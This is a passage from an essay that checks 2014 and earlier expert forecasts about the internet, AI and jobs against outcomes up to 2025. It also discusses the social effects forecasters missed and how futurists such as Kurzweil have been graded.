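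Testing this requires changing the habits of whole groups. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the largest social media platforms since December 2025, but the rule is nationwide, so researchers have no similar group of unaffected Australian teenagers for comparison. In January 2026, a team including Orben announced a trial with about 4,000 pupils in Bradford, England, designed to limit social media for whole year groups but not for others in the same schools.

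## The 2014 surveys about digital life and jobs in 2025

Pew and Elon's next canvassing asked eight questions about life in 2025. Between 25 November 2013 and 13 January 2014, they invited more than 12,000 people, some from their own lists and some through mailing lists, and 2,551 answered at least one question. About half of the respondents stayed anonymous, and 84% said they were based in North America. *What will digital life look like in 2025?* (Anderson, 2014) rounds the total up to "nearly 3,000" and lists the seven reports based on the canvassing.

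Most of the questions were yes-or-no questions about 2025. The table shows verdicts on four of them, with the end of that year as the deadline.

| Question about 2025 | Answers | Yes–no | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the Internet of Things have widespread and beneficial effects on everyday life? | 1,606 | 83%–17% | Connected doorbells, speakers and cars were common, but nobody has measured the net benefit | Widespread: happened. Beneficial: cannot be judged |
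| Will a major cyber attack have caused widespread harm to a nation? | 1,642 | 61%–39% | The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage worldwide | Happened in part |
| Will there be a secure, trusted and easy system of privacy rights? | 2,511 | 45%–55% | The United States still had no general federal privacy law | Did not happen |
| Will AI and robots have displaced more jobs than they created? | 1,896 | 48%–52% | American employers had about 21 million more jobs than in 2013 | Large net loss: did not happen. Small one: cannot be judged |

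The "Internet of Things" means everyday objects connected to the internet. Pew Research Center's *The Internet of Things Will Thrive by 2025* reports how experts split on it. Elon University reports how they split on privacy, and Kerner (2014), in *Six in 10 Experts Expect Major Cyber-Attack by 2025*, reports the share who expected a major cyberattack.

The cyber attack question defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine, wiped computers at ministries, banks and shipping companies. It happened before the 2025 deadline, but it caused less harm than the question specified and did not stop Ukraine from defending itself. The panel did better on this question than in 2004, when two thirds of respondents expected a devastating attack on the internet or the American power grid.

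### Fifteen theses about digital life

For the first report, Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* (2014), 1,867 people answered an open question about the internet's most significant effects on humanity by 2025. The report sorts their answers into fifteen theses: eight hopeful, six worried and one neutral. Pew did not publish how many respondents held each thesis, so we can't tell which ones the panel as a whole predicted. Eight of the fifteen are definite enough to score.

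| Thesis about 2025 | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The internet is everywhere and invisible, "flowing like electricity" | About three quarters of the world used it, mostly by looking at a phone | Everywhere: happened in part. Invisible: did not happen |
| Wearable devices and augmented reality monitor daily life, especially health | More than a third of American adults used a health wearable by 2022, but augmented-reality glasses were rare | Wearables: happened. Augmented reality: did not happen |
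| Political action gets easier, bringing peaceful change and more uprisings like the Arab Spring | Protesters brought down governments in Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025, with many deaths | Uprisings: happened. Peaceful change: happened in part |
| The internet splits into "the Internets" | Networks still shared the same protocols, but China and Russia blocked many foreign services | Happened in part |
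| Education spreads, with less money spent on buildings and teachers | Millions took free online courses, but American public schools spent about $16,500 per pupil in 2023, against $10,700 in 2013 | Spread: happened in part. Lower spending: did not happen |
| Online abuse evolves and grows | Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to online crime in 2024, against under $0.8 billion in 2013 | Happened |
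| Governments and companies try to assert control, and sometimes succeed | Governments shut down the internet 296 times in 54 countries in 2024 | Happened |
| People trade privacy for convenience, and only the well-off keep it | About 3 billion people had free encrypted messaging on WhatsApp | Trade: happened. Only the well-off: did not happen |

Only two of the eight forecasts came true in full, and both extended trends that were already in the news. In 2013 Edward Snowden had revealed how widely American intelligence agencies were collecting online data, and a forecast that governments would try to assert power and "at times succeed" was almost certain to come true. Some individual respondents made riskier forecasts. Paul Babbitt, a professor at Southern Arkansas University, expected governments to become much more effective at using the internet for political control, and in China and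 Russia they did. William Schrader, who co-founded the first commercial internet provider, expected the internet to defeat governments that tried to isolate their populations, but this mostly did not happen.

**Privacy.** The thesis about the well-off rested on a comment that only relatively rich and educated people would know how to protect themselves. This was not a good forecast, because protection did not continue to depend on knowledge. Companies turned some protections on for everyone, as WhatsApp did with encryption in 2016, and advertisers went on collecting data about rich and poor alike. The closest match to the forecast is the subscription Meta has offered Europeans since 2023, which lets them pay to avoid personalised advertisements.

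Aron Roberts, a software developer at Berkeley, thought sensors might let people adjust their medication "on a day-by-day basis or even an hour-by-hour basis". Some people with diabetes now wear pumps that adjust their insulin every few minutes. Sunil Gunderia, a mobile strategist, predicted that real-time monitoring would lengthen the average life. American life expectancy was 78.8 years in 2013 and 79.0 in 2024.

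Hal Varian expected online lessons to have a huge effect on literacy and numeracy, and one anonymous respondent expected master teachers to address the whole country while local teachers became tutors. Justin Reich, then a fellow at Harvard, disagreed. He predicted that "schools in 2025 will look an awful lot like schools in 2013", and apart from the pandemic closures he was right. In 2019 he reported that only about 3% of the people who signed up for free online courses from Harvard and MIT finished them.

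The other seven theses are too vague to judge. Three are hedged with "may": new "nations" of people with shared interests may emerge, divides between rich and poor may widen, and institutions may respond too slowly. Three others predict changes with no obvious measure, namely less ignorance, more awareness of one's own behaviour, and networks that are "even more disruptive". The last is the advice that foresight can make a difference.

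The comments behind these theses were often clearer than the theses themselves. Tim Bray, a veteran software developer, expected conspiracy theories to retreat to "dark corners of the discourse of civilization, where nice people don't go". But by 2025 America's health secretary was a man who had spent years promoting the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Manuel Landa, who ran a Mexican start-up, wrongly expected the internet to erase the idea of political borders by 2025. Robert McGrath, a retired software engineer, was one of the few to give a probability. He put the odds that cyberattacks would effectively destroy the internet by 2025 at 50/50, which gives him a Brier score of 0.25.

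### Would machines displace more jobs than they created?

The jobs question mentioned self-driving cars, robots and "intelligent digital agents that can act for you", then asked whether AI applications and robotic devices would have "displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) reports that 48% of the 1,896 respondents said yes and 52% said no. The gap was about 76 people, so the majority would have said yes if about 40 of those who said no had switched.

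The question set no minimum size for the loss. Among those Pew quotes as expecting a net loss, Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at SRI International, expected a "fairly small" one, while Stowe Boyd, the consultant who had foreseen a fragmented web, thought automation could affect up to half of all jobs. Oscar Gandy, a communications scholar, was sure the answer was yes if "displaced" included moving people into worse-paid work. John Markoff of the *New York Times* complained that he could not choose "too hard to predict", the answer he thought accurate.

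People who answered no mostly argued that machines had been replacing workers for two centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment. Many, including Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, added that somebody would have to build and service the new machines. Others thought some work needed empathy, creativity or judgement that no machine had. A fourth group argued that ten years was too short. Jari Arkko, who chaired the body that sets the internet's technical standards, pointed out that some of these technologies would take a long time to deploy widely. Regulation, liability and public hostility would slow them further.

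People who answered yes said history was a poor guide this time. Tom Standage of *The Economist* argued that earlier revolutions happened more slowly and moved people from one unskilled job to another, whereas AI threatened skilled jobs such as legal clerks' work. Mark Nall, a programme manager at NASA, thought AI was versatile enough to affect most sectors at once, so displaced workers would have nowhere else to find work. Many expected the middle class to shrink, and a few expected riots.

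The two sides disagreed most usefully about where new jobs come from. Karl Fogel, a software consultant who answered yes, observed that companies buy machines because the machines replace more people than it takes to build and maintain them. This refutes Cerf's argument about servicing the machines, but not the argument of Rob Atkinson, who ran a Washington think tank. Atkinson argued that automation lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things. Suppose a firm replaces ten clerks with software that two people can run. Eight jobs are gone, as Fogel says, but the firm's customers or owners now have most of eight salaries to spend, and much of that money will pay for somebody's work elsewhere.

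### Employment to the end of 2025

The employment totals support those who answered no. American employers had about 137 million jobs at the end of 2013 and about 158 million at the end of 2025. Over that period, unemployment fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from about 76% to about 81%. Part of this improvement was recovery from the 2008 recession, and anyone who assumed that employment would keep growing would have given the same answer.

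The employment totals can't show how many jobs AI and robots displaced or created, because nobody counts those jobs. Total employment could have grown even if automation caused a small net loss. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that industrial robots cost the United States about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, when total employment grew by tens of millions. If robots and software also caused a net loss after 2013, Epstein's forecast was correct and the 52% were wrong on the question as worded.

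In 2025, American employers added fewer than 200,000 jobs, which is very few for a year without a recession. AI may have contributed, but so may tariffs, lower immigration and cuts to the federal workforce.

Most studies of whole economies have found little effect from the chatbots and other generative AI that spread after late 2022. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had no significant change in pay or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in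 four countries, published in February 2026, more than 80% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a different result for young workers, using records from America's largest payroll company that followed millions of workers up to mid-2025. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

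Sceptics point out that technology companies overhired during the pandemic and that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, both of which would hurt beginners most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared workers within the same firm and when they excluded technology companies, which makes those explanations less convincing. However, hiring had begun to slow before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

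Other data suggest that employers are hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing them. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied 285,000 American firms and found that those adopting generative AI employed fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also attributed the fall in employment among young workers mostly to fewer of them finding a first job. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI, but some evidence that people aged 22 to 25 were finding jobs in those occupations less often.

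Two respondents had described this in 2014. Paul Saffo advised people to worry less about losing their current job and more about "the job you will never be offered". Mike Osswald, an executive at a marketing agency, predicted that businesses would move older staff into different jobs "and not hire younger people or veterans". Mark Johnson, the chief technology officer of a North Carolina network provider, instead expected older workers to suffer most because they found it harder to change jobs. So far the evidence favours Saffo and Osswald. The effect they described also made the jobs question hard to score, because counts of displaced jobs leave out jobs that firms never advertise.

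### Drivers, clerks and artists

**Driverless vehicles.** Boyd predicted that autonomous vehicles would bring "the immediate end of taxi drivers and truck drivers". But the number of American heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.6 million in 2013 to about 2 million in 2024. A business professor made the opposite mistake, predicting that automated cars would not come into use. By the end of 2025, Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in a handful of American cities. Doc Searls, a journalist at Harvard, came closest. He thought 2025 was probably too early for large numbers of self-driving cars, "except perhaps in a few isolated geographies", because century-old rules and habits would take time to change.

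The Microsoft researcher danah boyd suspected that automation would have its biggest impact in warehouses. Amazon alone had installed a million robots by the summer of 2025, yet employment in American warehouses had more than doubled since 2013. Online shopping had grown so fast that companies needed both the robots and more workers.

**Clerical work.** Respondents on both sides expected routine office work to shrink, and it did. American office and administrative jobs fell from about 21 million in 2013 to about 18 million in 2023, and the number of bank tellers fell by about a third. Most of this happened before chatbots, through online banking, electronic forms and self-service. Many respondents also used law as an example. An attorney at a large firm expected software to replace the thousands of lawyers who reviewed documents, and others named paralegals, but the United States had more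 lawyers and more paralegals in 2023 than in 2013.

Both sides were most wrong about creative work. Boyd, who expected machines to take over much other work, still thought jobs requiring creativity would remain for people. Celia Pearce, a professor of digital media who answered no, listed creativity and storytelling among the things computers would never fully achieve. But writing and illustration were among the first kinds of work that generative AI affected. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that in the eight months after ChatGPT appeared, advertisements for freelance writing and coding fell by 21% relative to those for manual-intensive work. Image generators had a similar effect on graphic design. Judith Donath of Harvard was an exception, predicting that software performers would first appear in crowd scenes, then play small speaking parts, and then perform whole films.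 Film-makers were already using such crowds at the time, and in 2023 American actors went on strike partly over digital copies of themselves.

### Whose reasoning held up?

The 52% gave the better answer, but some of their reasons were bad. Making and repairing machines has provided too few jobs to replace those lost, contrary to one of their arguments. Their claim that only people can create was wrong by 2025. Their claim about empathy has held up much better. In 2025, health care and social assistance added more jobs than the American economy did overall, because much of the rest of the economy shrank. Arkko's argument about slow deployment also held up, especially for vehicles, where the technology worked years before most people could use it.

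Employment grew, which is consistent with Atkinson's argument about prices and spending but does not prove it. In 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, it was also too early to tell whether the argument applies to machines that can do most kinds of office work.

The 48% correctly predicted which work software could do next, particularly customer service and routine analysis, but were wrong about how soon it would reduce total employment. They were also wrong about pay. Reich, who was accurate about schools, wrote that "the middle is moving to the bottom". David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that wages at the bottom grew fastest between 2020 and 2023, which reversed about a third of the rise in American wage inequality since 1980. This happened because workers were scarce after the pandemic and employers had to compete for waiters and shop staff.

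Varian wrongly expected machines to shorten the working week and leave the number of jobs unchanged. The average week in American private companies was about 34 hours in both 2013 and 2025, and the number of jobs grew.

### Did anyone foresee the language models?

Several respondents described what using a language model would be like. Cerf expected conversations with computers and thought that Google search was "likely to become a dialog". Google added a conversational mode to its search engine in 2025. Donath predicted that people online would often struggle to tell whether they were talking to a person or a program. In an experiment published in 2025, judges who chatted with a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time picked the program as the human 73% of the time. In answer to the open question, Markoff imagined a phone call in which malicious software spoke in the voice of one's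 mother. Fraudsters were cloning relatives' voices by 2023.

An anonymous software engineer at a large American technology company made the best forecast of progress in AI. The engineer wrote that AI had been oversold for so long that people had forgotten about it, that it would take them by surprise by 2025, and that it would pass adult reading comprehension tests by 2020. Programs from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly beat the human score on a standard reading test in January 2018. The engineer also thought that managing such systems would take skills beyond 95% of people, but ChatGPT spread quickly partly because anyone who could type a sentence could use it.

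The head of a company that built intelligent machines expected service industries to survive for about fifty years after 2025, until computers could process human language more accurately.

None of the respondents Pew quoted described a single program that could draft a contract, write software and draw a picture. Most imagined a separate tool for each job, as RAND's experts had in 1964. The AI they mentioned most often was Watson, the IBM system that had won a television quiz in 2011. The business professor who was wrong about cars said adapting Watson to any other purpose would take enormous effort. That was true of Watson, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Later that year, ChatGPT showed that a model trained mainly to predict text could switch from one task to another when a user asked.

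## Which social effects were missed, and why

The respondents of 2014 failed to foresee general-purpose language models, but these are a technology rather than a social effect. To show that a social effect was missed, a scorer has to establish that it was large and that forecasters did not expect it. Sometimes nobody raised the effect, sometimes a minority raised it but most others rejected or ignored it, and sometimes forecasters expected it but got its size or date wrong, or mistook a harm for a benefit or the reverse.

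More imagination helps forecasters only with effects that nobody has raised. When a minority has already raised an effect, the difficulty is deciding whether to believe them.

In a 1936 paper on unanticipated consequences, Robert Merton gave several reasons why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. One is ignorance, and another is the assumption that what worked before will work again. A third, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting one result so much that you don't consider the others. More recently, Parvin and Pollock argued that the phrase "unintended consequences" lets people avoid responsibility for results they could easily have foreseen (cited in Do and colleagues).

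The table lists five effects that proved large. The search figure comes from the 2024 ruling against Google, and the figure on Russian posts comes from Facebook's evidence to Congress. The fraud figure is from the UN human rights office, and the figure on app work is from a Pew survey.

| Effect | One measure of its size | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked feeds that advertisers pay for | Advertising brought Meta about $161 billion in 2024, 98% of its revenue | Nobody raised it |
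| Concentration of online activity in a few firms | Google handled almost 90% of American searches in 2020 | A minority raised it, most rejected it |
| Foreign influence campaigns | One Russian organisation's posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users between 2015 and 2017 | A minority raised it, most ignored it |
| Online fraud on an industrial scale | Gangs may have been forcing about 220,000 people in Myanmar and Cambodia to run scams in 2023 | Foreseen, but far too small |
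| Work assigned through apps | 16% of American adults had earned money this way by 2021 | Foreseen, but with the wrong sign |

The sections below name the earliest clear statement of each effect to emerge from the archives, though earlier ones may exist.

### Feeds that hold attention

Forecasters from Baran onwards expected personalised news, but they thought readers would choose it themselves. Negroponte's version in *Being Digital*, the "Daily Me", was software that would select news on the reader's behalf. Even the 2004 statement on politics predicted that people themselves would filter out views they disliked. In an engagement-ranked feed, however, the company's software chooses what people see, to keep them there longer and show them more advertisements.

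The Institute for the Future came closest in its 1982 study of videotex, 24 years before Facebook introduced its News Feed. The researchers forecast the role of advertisers and the collection of personal data, and they warned of "new dangers of manipulation or social engineering, either for political or economic gain" (quoted in Reinhold, 1982, *Technology Could Transform Society*).

Others later foresaw parts of it. In a 1994 article in Elon University's archive, Oscar Gandy predicted that our happiness would be an illusion, "artfully constructed for strategic ends". In 2004 the law professor Susan Crawford told Fox and colleagues that private firms would do most of the surveillance and use it "to market to us in ever-more-personalized ways". She did not expect the firms to hand the data to governments, which they often did.

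None of these people described an engagement-ranked feed, so "Nobody raised it" is the right classification for that specific effect. If the effect is defined more loosely, as advertisers paying for a medium that manipulates its users, then the institute foresaw it in 1982.

### A few large firms

The earliest clear warning about concentration came from John Monberg (1994) in an online magazine article, *Welcome to the Emerald City! Please Ignore the Man Behind the Curtain*. He expected commercial pressure to control information more than government censorship would. In extracts held in Elon University's archive, he predicted that media conglomerates would grow through mergers, and that a company that owned "the single wire into the household" could charge high fees and shut out competitors. He therefore expected online social spaces to be expensive.

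Monberg correctly predicted that a few firms would dominate, but was wrong about how they would do it. Google and Facebook did not own the wire, and they charged their users nothing. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, and Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default. If a government had acted on Monberg's warning by regulating the wire, its rules would not have applied to a free search engine.

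James Brancheau, the analyst who foresaw new companies building on advertising revenue, made a more accurate forecast in 2004. He expected profits to go to "digital media titans", possibly from outside the industry, because existing companies were moving too slowly.

Most prominent forecasters expected control of communications and media to become less concentrated. Huber thought that communications monopolies would not return, and Negroponte wrote that the media empires were dissolving into cottage industries. According to Fox and colleagues' summary of his work, Pool expected networked computers to form an open, free-wheeling system and worried that regulators would interfere with it.

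The panels came closest to voting on concentration in 2010, when they chose between two futures for disputes over online information. Only a third of respondents chose the future in which institutions that controlled the network and much of its content won the right to manage how people got information.

### Foreign influence and fraud

In July 1995 Charles Swett, an official at the US Defense Department, wrote an assessment of the internet's strategic importance. In a passage in Elon University's archive, he suggested that analysts could get early warning of events abroad by monitoring public messages. Elsewhere he warned that hostile groups could plant deceptive messages among politically active people online, and proposed that the department use the internet for its own psychological operations.

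None of the survey statements scored above mentioned foreign influence. After Russia's 2016 campaign had become public, *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* (Anderson and Rainie, 2017) asked experts whether false and misleading narratives online would decrease over the coming decade. They were evenly split.

The figure of 126 million is the number of people who may have seen a Russian post, and doesn't measure how many changed their minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied American Twitter users in 2016 and found that 1% of them accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The campaigns caused years of political argument, but their direct effect on voters may have been tiny, so the failure to forecast them is less serious than their reach suggests.

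Respondents raised fraud without being prompted. In 2004 one anonymous respondent called the internet "a cesspool of spam, porn, phishing" and expected this to discourage serious use. Another, also anonymous, predicted that "hucksters of all descriptions" would make large social networks less useful. Peter Levine, who was accurate about civic groups, admitted that "nuisances, like spam, viruses, and comment spam" were already worse than he would have predicted.

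Modern scam compounds have managers, scripts and shifts, and many of their workers are themselves victims of trafficking. The people they defraud often pay in cryptocurrency, which did not exist until 2009. Most respondents seem to have thought of online fraud as a nuisance. The respondents also expected fraud to drive people away from the internet, but people stayed online, and the number of potential victims grew by billions.

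### Work assigned through apps

The 2004 respondent was right that nobody would make cappuccinos from home, but the internet still changed in-person work. Software now directs drivers, couriers and cleaners to their next job, often sets the price, and can block workers whose ratings fall too low. Since Baran's study in 1970, forecasters had mostly asked where people would work, so the internet seemed unlikely to change jobs that had to be done in person.

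The earliest clear forecast that networks would distribute work came from outside the surveys. In a 1998 *Harvard Business Review* article on the "e-lance economy", Thomas Malone and Robert Laubacher of MIT expected freelancers to find one another online, form temporary teams and work without a manager. People did start to get work online, and some programmers and designers have the independence the article described. For most drivers and couriers, though, the forecast got the direction of change wrong. It predicted more freedom from supervision, but an app now does the manager's job.

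### What two forecasters said afterwards

Jamais Cascio, who said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, told Vogels and colleagues that the early popularity of chat programs such as ICQ and IRC had been evidence of it. Telephone companies and the videotex industry had already underestimated how much people wanted to talk to one another, so this was at least the third time forecasters had made that mistake.

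Cascio also described how he and others had correctly argued that the internet would let marginalised groups find each other. They assumed this was good, forgetting that some groups are marginalised "because they are actively harmful". This resembles Merton's immediacy of interest, since people who hoped the internet would help dissidents and minorities had little reason to ask who else it would help.

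It is still unclear how large an effect Cascio missed. He called emotion the key story of the internet in the 2010s, but the experiments in which people left social media found only small improvements in mood.

Christine Boese correctly forecast polarisation in 2008. She based her forecast on her 1998 doctoral thesis, which described how online groups retreated among like-minded people, gained confidence, went out to argue with opponents, and then retreated again, with their positions growing more extreme each time. But she told Vogels and colleagues that the "social feed" and algorithmic personalisation, which many people now blame for polarisation, were not yet "a powerful social force" when she wrote, so her forecast did not include them.

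Boese still underestimated how far polarisation would go. She had thought it needed the disconnection of online life to escalate, and its spread into face-to-face life "GREATLY surprised" her. She attributes much of that spread to cable news, especially Fox News. She had worked at CNN while its sister channel was hiring opinionated hosts. If she is right, her forecast came true partly because of television, not only the internet.

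### Four explanations

**The business model did not exist yet.** This best explains why forecasters missed work arranged through apps. Apple opened its app store in 2008, and Uber took its first passengers in San Francisco in 2010. To predict such work before then, a forecaster would have had to imagine the phone, the app and the company.

This explanation works less well for the failure to foresee the effects of feeds. Television had always sold its audience to advertisers, and in 1973 the artists Richard Serra and Carlota Fay Schoolman made a video telling viewers that they were the product. In the mid-1990s it was still unclear who would pay for the internet. Monberg expected high prices, and Robert Metcalfe, in his column predicting the internet's collapse, called flat monthly fees a "naive" business model that could not finance growth. But by the autumn of 2011, Facebook had both a ranked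 feed and a large advertising business, and Pew and Elon still did not ask about the combination. Monopolies, fraud and propaganda are much older than computers, so a new business model explains at most the scale of those effects.

None of the fourteen statements in the 2004 survey directly covered any of the five effects, so no panel voted on them. But respondents could also comment freely on which institutions would change most, what had surprised them and what they wanted to see next, and hardly anyone mentioned the five effects. Respondents complained about fraud, but nobody Fox and colleagues quote described a ranked feed. The even split in 2017 also shows that a panel may not give a useful answer even when asked about an effect.

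**The experts were mostly builders and enthusiasts.** Many of the 2004 respondents were early users of the internet, and roughly a third worked for companies or consulting firms. They still expected some harms, and agreed most strongly with the statements about a devastating attack and growing surveillance. But they seem to have worried most about people misusing a system, by breaking into it or spying through it. Ranked feeds, dominant firms and app work come from systems that do what their owners want. Gandy, Monberg and Boese, who all studied communication or its social effects, were more alert to this. Three people are too few to show that this background helped, though, and Pool found that social scientists produced few good forecasts about the telephone.

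More recent research suggests that people who build technology care about its side effects but lack the time and methods to consider them. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, who generally thought it important to consider the side effects of their research but rarely did so. They had no formal process for it, and academia rewarded fast publication.

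A catalogue of past harms can help experts think of more possible harms. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to collect harms from technology journalism. Nine computer scientists listed every harm they could think of or find online, then added seven more on average using the catalogue. But listing more harms does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate, and a catalogue compiled in 2004 could not have included engagement-ranked feeds.

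**Social effects depend on how people respond to one another.** This best explains why forecasters missed the effects of feeds. Suppose a company ranks posts by the number of replies they get. Writers notice that angry posts reach more people, so they write more of them. Readers reply, the replies push those posts higher, and politicians copy what works. A forecaster could understand the software perfectly and still not predict these reactions.

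An experiment published in 2006 shows how people's influence on one another can make outcomes harder to predict. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose alone. Others were divided into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. In those groups the hits were bigger but harder to predict, and the same song could do well in one group and poorly in another.

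The experiment also shows why this explanation does not work for concentration. Popular songs took a larger share whenever people could see the counts, so a forecaster could have predicted a few big winners without knowing which songs they would be. The economist Brian Arthur had shown in 1989 how a product that becomes more valuable with each new user can take over a market. Experts in 1994 could have applied this to the internet, although nobody could have named Google, which was founded four years later.

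### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people learn about a technology's effects too late to do much about them. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his claim that social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology". The quoted claim is too strong, because people predicted at least part of each of the five effects early on.

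Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote a more careful version that fits the record much better, that too little can be known early about a technology's harms "to warrant controlling its development". Monberg's warning was public in 1994, but no government could have justified restricting an industry based on a magazine article, especially when better-known experts expected the opposite. Monberg himself wrote that by the time people became aware of the consequences, "it will be too late to act".

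Google also fits the other half of the dilemma, that control is slow and costly once the harm is clear. The US government sued Google over search in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge declined to make the company sell its web browser.

### Why it helps little that somebody knew

For most of the five effects, someone predicted something close to what happened. This does not show that experts as a group foresaw the effects or that everyone else should have listened, because the people who were right were hard to identify at the time and were not reliably right about other things.

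In his main comment in the 2004 survey, for example, Metcalfe predicted that governments would tend towards democracy, that migration to cities would reverse, that the internet would replace schools, and that video blogs would replace television channels. The last prediction now looks perceptive, though television channels survived. The other three were wrong. Metcalfe had invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, so his credentials supported all four predictions equally.

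A dissenting forecast is useful only if something known in advance, such as the forecaster's record or method, suggests that it is more likely to be right than other dissenting forecasts. Suppose a survey produces 300 warnings that most respondents reject, and six come true. A minority foresaw each of the six, but someone who acted on one of the 300 at random would have had a 2% chance of being right.

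Collingridge's answer was to rely less on prediction. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping options open, making decisions easy to correct, and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. American regulators did something like this in 2003, when they required mobile operators to let departing customers keep their numbers. The rule made it easier to leave any operator, so regulators didn't have to forecast which one would become too powerful.

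## Which forecasters did better

A warning that few others share is easier to act on if the person giving it has a good record or a sound method. Several researchers have graded individual forecasters to find out whether such people exist, but mostly on forecasts about technology or world politics rather than the social effects of technology.

### Futurists graded as written

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu graded older predictions to learn which ways of predicting the next 10 to 50 years deserve trust. He used older ones because hardly anyone who makes such predictions today has a record long enough to check. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people he already thought were good.

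He graded each prediction as written. If it joined two claims with "and", both had to come true. He counted near misses as wrong and didn't treat a statement that something "may" happen as a prediction. The table also includes Steve Yegge, who wasn't on the list.

| Forecaster | What Luu graded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 59 predictions, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
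| Patrick Dixon, business speaker | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 9 predictions from 2004, mostly five to ten years ahead | 50% |

Others on the list, including Alvin Toffler, made predictions too vague to score. The same was true of Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft leaders, whose memos from the 1990s became public in the antitrust case against the company. The memos gave few dates, but Luu found their general picture uncannily accurate. For example, the Microsoft leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and that this threatened Microsoft.

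Luu concluded that the accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and studied their own past mistakes. The poor ones applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. Dixon, for instance, was roughly right about the falling price of phone lines but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He misjudged how people would respond to lower prices, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

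The main weakness of this comparison is how Luu found the accurate forecasters. Nobody on Wikipedia's list did well, so he added Yegge and the Microsoft leaders from memory, and he admits that this could introduce bias. People tend to remember forecasters who were right, including those who were lucky. Luu doubts that luck explains Yegge's record, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. But Yegge was predicting his own industry over a fairly short period, and nine predictions are very few. A forecaster with a true hit rate anywhere between about 25% and 75% could easily get half of them right.

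People with inside knowledge of the industry could still forecast badly. In 2007 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

### Kurzweil's score, from 86% to 7%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, all from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a few years. His admirers often say that 86% of his predictions came true, a figure that combines the correct and "essentially correct" ones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book and found 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct.

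In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, split the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated from "true" to "false". A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated nearly all the statements again. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019.

| Grader | Target year | Right | Wrong |
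|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Various, up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

For the volunteers, "right" includes "weakly true" and "wrong" includes "weakly false". For Kurzweil, "right" includes "essentially correct".

The graders disagreed, for example, about Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 that "cables are disappearing" and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless.

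- **Kurzweil** marked this correct. Wireless connections were spreading, and he pointed out that he had not said cables would be gone.
- **Armstrong**, in a trial grading of ten predictions, called it weakly true. Wireless parts had become more common, but his own office was full of cables.
- **A reader of Armstrong's trial** went through the devices one at a time, and judged Kurzweil right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three.
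- **Luu** marked it wrong, because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

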